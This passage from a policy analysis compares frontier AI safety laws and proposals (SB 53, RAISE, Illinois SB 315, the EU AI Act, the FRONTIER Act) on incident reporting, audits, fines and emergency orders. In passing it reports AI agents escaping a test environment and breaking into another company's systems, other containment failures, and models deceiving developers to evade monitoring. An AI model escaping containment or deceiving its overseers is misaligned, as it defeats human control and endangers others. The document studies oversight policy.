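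Differences between state laws could cause developers more trouble than the hours spent on reporting. States may define an incident differently or set different deadlines, so lawyers would have to check every event against every statute. Mistakes could be expensive, since SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If several states required a filing before release, developers couldn't release a model until they had completed the slowest one, and the delay would add to their costs.

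McKernon and colleagues want registries to be interoperable and follow international standards, partly to limit this burden. Governments could, for example, agree on a common form and let a developer submit it once. They would first have to agree on which models to cover and what counts as an incident.

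## Can a regulator that only receives reports change what developers do?

Reporting places little burden on developers, mainly because it leaves them free to decide what to release. Critics object that this freedom may leave a regulator aware that a model is dangerous but with no power to stop its release. In the running example, the developer could report its finding of 10 March in full and still lawfully release the model on 1 April.

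The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or current proposal requires developers' safety practices to be adequate for the risks they create. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 gives no one in the state that power.

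A report can affect a release if somebody acts on it. Customers may switch to a competitor, an injured person may sue, and a prosecutor may find evidence for a case under existing law. A developer that expects these consequences may fix its model before releasing it. The strength of this pressure depends largely on what the developer must disclose and whether anyone can check those disclosures.

### The California, New York and Illinois laws

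SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned some releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July.

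All three laws share SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and its main duties on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The table shows the main differences, based largely on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework*.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
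|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Signed on 6 July 2026 |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
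| **Outside audit** | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments | Optional | Compulsory every year |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Filing on ownership and business details** | No | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the developer decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from internal use. The law doesn't prescribe the answers. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, said, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, under which a company must describe its risks to investors but no official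 decides whether its shares are a good buy.

In a comparison for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. He argues that it holds developers to their safety commitments. Enforcing those commitments is the most direct way these laws can affect a release, because they turn a published promise into a legal duty.

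But the developer can change its commitments. Suppose the company in the example had committed never to release a model with a weapons capability and weak safeguards, then deleted that commitment on 30 March. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish and explain a material change to its framework. On a plain reading, the public might not see the change until 29 April, four weeks after the release. A court might refuse to accept a change made to allow the release, but nothing in the Act forbids it.

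SB 53 also gives the state some information that doesn't depend on a release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. An official might learn, before customers can use a model, that it tends to evade its developer's oversight. But the summary doesn't have to mention the finding of 10 March, because that danger comes from outsiders using the model.

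### Which incidents must developers report?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most people would probably expect a law on AI incidents to cover this. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the text of the Act, requires developers to report any of four events:

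- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The Act defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

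A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage could fall only under the last item. OpenAI's duty to report it would depend on whether its agents had deceived the company, how much the deception raised the risk of a catastrophe, and what the test was for. The definition also leaves out the theft of a frontier model's weights by a foreign government, which the developer would not have to report until somebody was hurt.

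Legislators chose this narrow definition late in the process. According to a staff analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments limited certain kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. The whistleblower part of the Act is slightly broader and counts a theft of weights that leads to property damage. The EU's AI Act has a similar difficulty. It requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the whole duty depends on what that phrase means.

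The public can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported in California. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary until 1 January 2027. That summary will combine the incidents and leave out names. Most of what the public knows about incidents comes from announcements by the organisations involved. In the weeks before 24 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AISI all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026).

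Those announcements show that companies sometimes disclose embarrassing events without a clear legal duty. Mackenzie Arnold, who directs LawAI's work on US policy, still concluded that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory incident reports, but also the ability to investigate serious incidents, more information about internal use and a government that has planned its response in advance.

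### Are the fines large enough?

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, down from $10 million in the original bill, according to the Assembly analysis. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in $10 million in revenue in less than an hour and a half.

A $1 million fine may still be enough to make companies file reports, since filing would probably cost far less. It is a much weaker reason to delay a release, because a month's wait could postpone hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. A company that had promised in its framework to wait could break the promise, pay the maximum fine for one violation and still make much more money than if it had waited. The 2024 registry proposal instead favored fines that rise with a company's turnover.

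The penalty clause in SB 53 also applies only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the Act sets no fine for failing to do so. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, so a competitor or customer can't enforce the law if the state has other priorities.

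The most specific public allegation under SB 53 came in September 2026, when the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had committed at least three violations. In a framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to assess each new model for four risks and assign it one of three tiers for each: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, OpenAI gave none of them a tier in any category.

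OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking. It described the May framework as an explanation of how its practices fit regulatory requirements. But the Midas Project says the older document includes no assessment for loss of control, an omission that matters because OpenAI's agents had escaped in July.

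Anyone can check this allegation as The Midas Project did, by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it published. That is a real advantage of public frameworks over a confidential registry. But even if a court counted each of the 12 missing tiers as a separate violation, OpenAI would owe at most $12 million. The comparison also can't show whether the models were safe, since OpenAI could have assigned all 12 tiers badly.

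### What happens when nobody collects the fines

American medical research shows that a reporting duty may achieve little without enforcement. Since 2007, federal law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, usually within a year of completing the trial. The law allows fines of $10,000 a day, since raised for inflation, for sponsors that ignore an official notice.

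*Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) covered 13,327 trials that ended between 2008 and 2012. Sponsors had posted results within a year for only 13% of them, though some had legal permission to wait. The government issued clearer rules, which took effect in 2017. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covered 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of these trials and for 64% in total, and the regulator had not yet fined anyone.

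These figures don't prove that fines would have solved the problem. Companies complied more often than other sponsors, such as universities, which may have had fewer staff for the job. An AI regulator would also find enforcement easier, because it would track perhaps a dozen companies instead of thousands of trials, and frontier model releases are public. But the failure on ClinicalTrials.gov involved facts that sponsors already had and a deadline that anyone could check. An agency that doesn't enforce a duty that simple is unlikely to do better when a report depends on a developer's judgement about whether a model might escape the developer's control.

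### Does bad publicity change behaviour?

The Toxics Release Inventory is a more encouraging example. In 1986, two years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress required American factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released each year. The law set no limit on the releases and relied on neighbours, journalists and investors to read the figures.

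Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the US government first published it, in 1989. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of chemicals that were listed throughout that period fell by almost half.

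It is hard to say how much of this fall the inventory caused. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and many factories would have had to clean up anyway. Bui (2005) studied oil refineries and concluded that rules on other pollutants might explain some of the reductions in toxic releases. Some of the reported reductions may also not have happened. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always appear in the readings.

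AI developers may feel less pressure from publicity than factories did. The inventory listed each factory's pollution in pounds, so a newspaper could list the worst polluters in town. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, but each developer chooses its own tests and risk levels, so a reader can't easily tell whether one company's "Critical" is worse than another's "tier three." Some customers might even take a high risk rating for hacking as a sign that the model is good at programming.

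Air monitors also let researchers check factories' reports without the owners' cooperation. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale, but if only the developer's staff can use a model, outsiders have to rely on what the company reports or get its permission to test the model.

### Who can check what developers say?

A company's own report can miss what an outside reviewer with internal access would find. In November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to internal data and said that the report understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. An official with only the August report would have underestimated the pace of progress at one of the world's leading developers.

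Understating the pace may be legal. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had interpreted the evidence unreasonably when even METR was unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's redactions also prevent the public from checking METR's own estimate. If the missing details would help other developers speed up their research, publishing them might have increased the risk being assessed. Under SB 53, developers can redact required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could then ask for the original. With a voluntary assessment, there is no guarantee that the developer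 will explain its redactions or keep the full version.

Moses argues in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) that developers' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important information. METR's review supports this for one report by one company, which isn't enough to show a consistent pattern. But Anthropic invited a critic to look at its data, and developers that don't invite critics may write worse reports.

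Illinois is the only state that will require developers to submit to outside checks. New York's lawmakers dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California's legislature added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, according to CSIS. OpenAI and Anthropic did not join the technology lobby's campaign against the Illinois bill, and OpenAI endorsed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

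The Illinois auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework. They would probably notice if a company had promised risk tiers but not assigned them. But if the framework were too lenient, a developer could pass its audit and still release a dangerous model.

Employees can also reveal what a report leaves out. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the complaints with directors every quarter.

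In the example, an engineer who saw the results of 10 March could alert the attorney general that day, three weeks before the transparency report appeared. This is probably the earliest warning that SB 53 makes possible. But the Act's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and the legislature dropped contractors from the bill. A salesperson who overheard that the safeguards had failed would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The attorney general would also need a legal ground for acting on the tip, such as evidence that the developer had broken a promise in its framework.

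### Investigations and lawsuits under older laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could investigate frontier developers without a new AI law because it has long had the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. By the start of October 2026, news reports described a growing FTC inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The agency had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported later that month that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

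An FTC subpoena can get much more information from a developer than a disclosure law like SB 53. The developer chooses what to put in a summary, but the FTC can demand the emails and test logs behind it. The agency can also compare those records with the developer's published safety claims. If a company says it tests every model for loss of control and its files show otherwise, the FTC may have a deception case.

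The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice, but it can get an order that lasts 20 years and fine the company more than $50,000 for each later violation. It can also ask a court to block a practice that is likely to cause substantial harm, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm and the benefits don't outweigh it. That might let the FTC stop a dangerous release even if the developer had described the danger honestly, but it would be a novel use of the law, and the agency would have to persuade a judge. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

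California has gone further against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face breach and subpoenaed the company at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The state also accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports.

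Public nuisance is a centuries-old legal claim that governments have used against polluters and, more recently, opioid companies. A court that finds a public nuisance can order the defendant to end it, so if California wins, a judge could require OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models. That would matter far more to the company than a $1 million fine. The state still has to prove its case, and courts have disagreed about how far the claim extends beyond its traditional uses.

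Private lawsuits can also give developers a reason to act on what they report. If someone used the model in the example to make a weapon, the victims could cite the developer's published test results as proof that it knew of the danger. The company might fix the safeguards before 1 April to avoid such a case, but its lawyers might just as easily make the summary as vague as the statute allows, or discourage the next test.

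All of these routes are slow. About four months passed between the Hugging Face breach and California's lawsuit, long enough for models' time horizons to double at the rate METR currently estimates. A judgment could take years. In the example, the FTC or the attorney general would have to learn of the finding soon after 10 March and get a court order by 1 April. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to publish the results until the day of release, so the government would probably start too late unless an employee came forward.

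Disclosures can also lead lawmakers to add stronger rules. In September 2026, after a summer of containment failures, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside AI companies, kill switches and broader incident reporting. The recommendations were due on 16 November, according to Moses. SB 53 may have contributed little to this order, since OpenAI and the others had announced the failures themselves. Moses also notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, so a developer that reported a dangerous model on 1 April could sell it for nine months before a law passed in response applied to it.

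## Can safety standards bind developers without prior approval?

Newsom asked state agencies to study some measures that go well beyond reporting but don't require a licence, such as independent verification and kill switches. Legislators have at least six such options. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest and applies each to the developer that discovered its model's weapons capability on 10 March.

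| Option | What the developer must do | Is the release on 1 April legal? |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow its own framework** | Keep its published safety promises | Yes, unless it promised not to release such a model |
| **Minimum content for frameworks** | Include the rules that the government specifies | Yes, unless the government specified a rule for this danger |
| **Outside audit** | Let an auditor inspect its records | As above, but an auditor may later expose a broken promise |
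| **Duty of care** | Take reasonable precautions against a catastrophe | Probably not, though a court may take years to say so |
| **Compulsory testing** | Let government testers examine the model | Yes, even if they confirm the danger |
| **Power to withdraw** | Obey an order to restrict or withdraw the model | Yes, until the government issues an order |

How to rank a duty of care against compulsory testing is debatable. A duty of care can make releasing a model illegal, which compulsory testing doesn't, but government testers can produce evidence much faster than a lawsuit can.

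California's SB 53 already includes the first option and a weak form of the second, since developers must cover ten subjects in their frameworks but can write almost anything about them. In a stronger version, the government would set some of the content itself. For instance, it could forbid the release of a model with a weapons capability until outside testers had tried and failed to get past its safeguards.

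### The release bans that California and New York dropped

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. The developer then had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm, the developer could not release it or use it for much beyond training and evaluation.

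Developers would not have needed any official's approval. The developer would judge the risk itself, an outside auditor would check its compliance every year, and the attorney general could sue. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum would be $100 million.

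Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of compute thresholds. But a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations but omits SB 1047's release ban, shutdown requirement and compulsory audits.

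The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul required amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million.

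"Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, and weak evaluations make it harder to apply. A careful developer could release a model in good faith and later have a court find the risk unreasonable. But American courts have applied similar standards to new technologies for more than a century, and people injured by a model can already try to sue its developer for negligence. The bans would have let the state act before anyone was hurt. The running example would be a clear case of unreasonable risk, because the developer's own tests show that the model has the weapons capability and that its safeguards fail.

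### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act kept a legal duty to reduce risk. Its rules on systemic risk apply by default to models above its compute threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller ones. After notifying the Commission, the developer must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay
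- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These duties also apply to open-weight models, although the Act exempts less powerful ones from some paperwork.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's claim that no law requires adequate safety practices is therefore too strong if it includes Europe. But the Act doesn't say how much risk is too much. Part of the answer comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

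Under the safety chapter, a developer defines levels of risk and decides in advance which ones are acceptable. It assesses each model against them, usually with help from independent evaluators, and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office around the time of release. If the risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. The AI Office reads the report, but the developer does not need its approval to release the model.

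The developer in the example would probably have to fix its safeguards before 1 April. If it had set criteria loose enough to make the 10 March finding acceptable, the Commission might still disagree, because it can enforce the Act's duty to mitigate risk regardless of the developer's framework.

The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, either itself or through experts it appoints. It can also request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although the Act calls these requests, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

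The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By December 2026, the Commission had had these powers for four months, too short a time to tell whether it would use them against a large American company.

### The FRONTIER Act

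The closest American equivalent is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In June 2026, they released a 269-page draft of a broader AI law (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). In July, they introduced its core provisions on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

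The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, divides developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Which developers | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
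| **Large** | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| **Very large** | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether its safety practices are adequate |

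A developer enters a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion on research but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a framework or hire an auditor.

Under the bill, a large developer can't lawfully develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration statement on file, but no official has to accept the statement. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts but nothing about its models, so the government would learn much less from it than from a filing in Hadfield's registry. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day.

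The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is broader than California's. Developers would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July escape of its agents within 72 hours. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and such gaps can take a long time to fill. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents, and that four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

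A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks. These requirements could turn the frameworks into real standards, or they could just repeat the bill's list of subjects. The Under Secretary could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less compute than the threshold, only Congress could extend the law to cover those models.

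Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $1 million for each day they continue, so a developer that broke a promise for a month could owe $30 million. This is a clear improvement on SB 53, but it is still only as much as Anthropic would earn in about four hours.

### Judging whether safety practices are adequate

The yearly audit in the middle tier, like the one in Illinois, only checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The bill therefore adds independent verification organisations for the largest developers. The Under Secretary would license these organisations to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Each would report at least every six months, and within seven days of learning that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

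Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a release carried an expected harm of $20 billion. If the verifier expected $30 billion in benefits, the developer would pass even if another week of work could halve the risk, because passing doesn't depend on whether the developer could easily reduce the risk further. The chance of a catastrophe is also much harder to estimate than this example implies.

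When a verifier finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the verifier's opinion.

But the bill doesn't expressly require the developer to make the corrections. It sets penalties for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or file the summary, so a company could respond that it planned to do nothing and still comply. The Under Secretary might be able to require corrections, because the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Without such rules, the verifier's judgement is mostly informative rather than binding, unless the danger is serious enough for an emergency order.

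### Emergency orders

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, and the harm must be at least as large as SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk requires.

The Secretary would start by issuing a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, that would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

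Suppose the developer in the example is in the top tier, and its verifier concludes on 10 March that releasing the model would pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier must alert the Secretary by 13 March. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 20 March, the developer can't release the model on 1 April. It has until 30 March to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 29 April to decide, and until 4 May to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order issued on 4 May would last until 2 August.

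The developer could challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Before the final order, courts could hear only constitutional objections. A company that the Secretary stopped by mistake might lose more than a month of sales before a judge could assess the evidence. Such delays would still do much less harm than making every developer wait for approval, because they would affect only developers that the government had singled out.

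Violating an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Executives at a company with Anthropic's revenue would probably worry more about prison than about the fine.

The order depends on the Secretary finding out in time. Only verifiers have a duty to raise the alarm, and only the largest developers must hire one. A smaller developer with the same worrying test results could wait to publish them until it releases the model on 1 April. The bill also has no whistleblower protection to encourage an engineer to come forward earlier.

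The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would replace improvised interventions with a process that has deadlines, a written explanation and a hearing. But if Commerce misjudged a danger, no other agency could intervene on the same grounds.

### Compulsory testing without a veto

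OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June 2026. It would require the most capable models to be evaluated by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded.

Developers could then no longer avoid bad results by skipping a test. In the example, government testers would look for the weapons capability whether or not the company wanted them to, and the public would learn what they found. The company could still release the model on 1 April.

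Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, argues that in practice the evaluation would work like a "well-funded government red team" attached to a disclosure rule. Khan thinks this would work for most risks but not for the worst ones, because publishing a warning doesn't prevent a model's release and holding a company liable can't undo a biological attack.

Under the blueprint, Congress would also set a deadline for CAISI to finish testing. If CAISI misses it, the developer may release the model without penalty. Khan objects that testing would then be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. A single extension of two weeks, for example, would be a fairly small burden on developers, but unlimited extensions would amount to licensing.

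Whether CAISI could meet its deadlines depends largely on its staff. Khan estimates that Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would give CAISI roughly $100 million a year. Khan thinks computing power would be a smaller problem than hiring experts whom AI companies also want or setting up computers that can handle classified information. With a good test, CAISI might be as quick as AISI was with GPT-6.2 Astra. But Khan finds no accepted way to measure the danger from loss of control or from AI that improves itself, two of the risks the blueprint emphasises.

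Anthropic published a competing proposal eight days later. As Khan describes it, the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. This would be a licence if developers had to pass the tests before releasing a model, but compulsory testing with a veto if they could release it unless the government objected. The second arrangement would deal with Khan's main criticism.

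Khan also warns that Congress could cancel state laws immediately, while evaluation methods and qualified auditors would take years to develop. The FRONTIER Act has a version of this problem. It would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says this part of the bill targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The restriction on states has no delayed start date, but large developers would not need a federal framework or audit for at least a year. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if no organisation qualified.

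Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect. Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further by keeping state frontier AI laws in force unless the federal law set mandatory standards, required models to pass an evaluation and allowed the government to stop dangerous ones.

### The Senate draft

In September 2026, Senators Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair), John Thune (the Republican leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a bill that would go further than the FRONTIER Act in at least one respect. Its duty of care would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Stan, who summarises a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The government could also block the release of certain unsafe models, and developers could challenge that decision in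 federal court.

The FRONTIER Act has no general duty of care, so a careless developer would face no penalty under the Act unless the developer broke a more specific rule or the Secretary found an imminent catastrophe. Under the Senate draft, carelessness itself could be illegal. But a developer could pursue the "goal" of preventing catastrophe and still take poor precautions. The final wording would determine whether a court judged the developer by its intentions or by whether its precautions were reasonable.

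The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have to block models. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the text, although the senators had not made it public. The financial news service Newsquawk, citing Punchbowl News, reported that the senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. Anthropic had objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to halt its activities.

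That objection seems to conflict with Anthropic's own proposal to let the government block models, though the two may be consistent, since a veto over models that fail a defined test is narrower than an open-ended power over a company. Both the House bill and the Senate draft would override some state AI laws, so a weak compromise could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

### Who pays the auditors?

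A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that is too critical. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this for the yearly compliance audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. But the developer can still hire a different firm the next year, which gives an auditor that wants to keep its client a reason to be lenient.

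An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the auditing arrangement can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In the experiment, some factories instead received randomly assigned auditors who earned a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the payment alone contributed. Checking whether an AI developer has adequate safeguards is also much harder than measuring factory pollution.

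Congress could copy most of this system. The Under Secretary could assign verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from an industry fee, and CAISI could repeat a sample of their tests. Khan suggests rotating auditors or having someone other than the developer choose them. Khan also asks why a country with only about five frontier developers needs private auditors, since government staff could probably start sooner and would not depend on the companies for income. Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise wants the government to do this work first and hand it to approved private firms later if a healthy market develops.

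The FRONTIER Act gives licensed verifiers one strong reason to be strict. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of it. Few firms would take the job without some protection, because a single claim could bankrupt them. However, a verifier that was merely careless would risk only its licence.

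### Models that people have already copied

None of these options gives a government much control over a model once its weights are public. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helps them continue the forbidden activity. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights on 1 April and runs them independently. Even if Congress extended orders to everyone, American officials probably could not find every copy, especially abroad. A recall in the EU would have the same problem. SB 1047's drafters accepted this limit and applied the bill's shutdown requirement only to copies the developer controlled.

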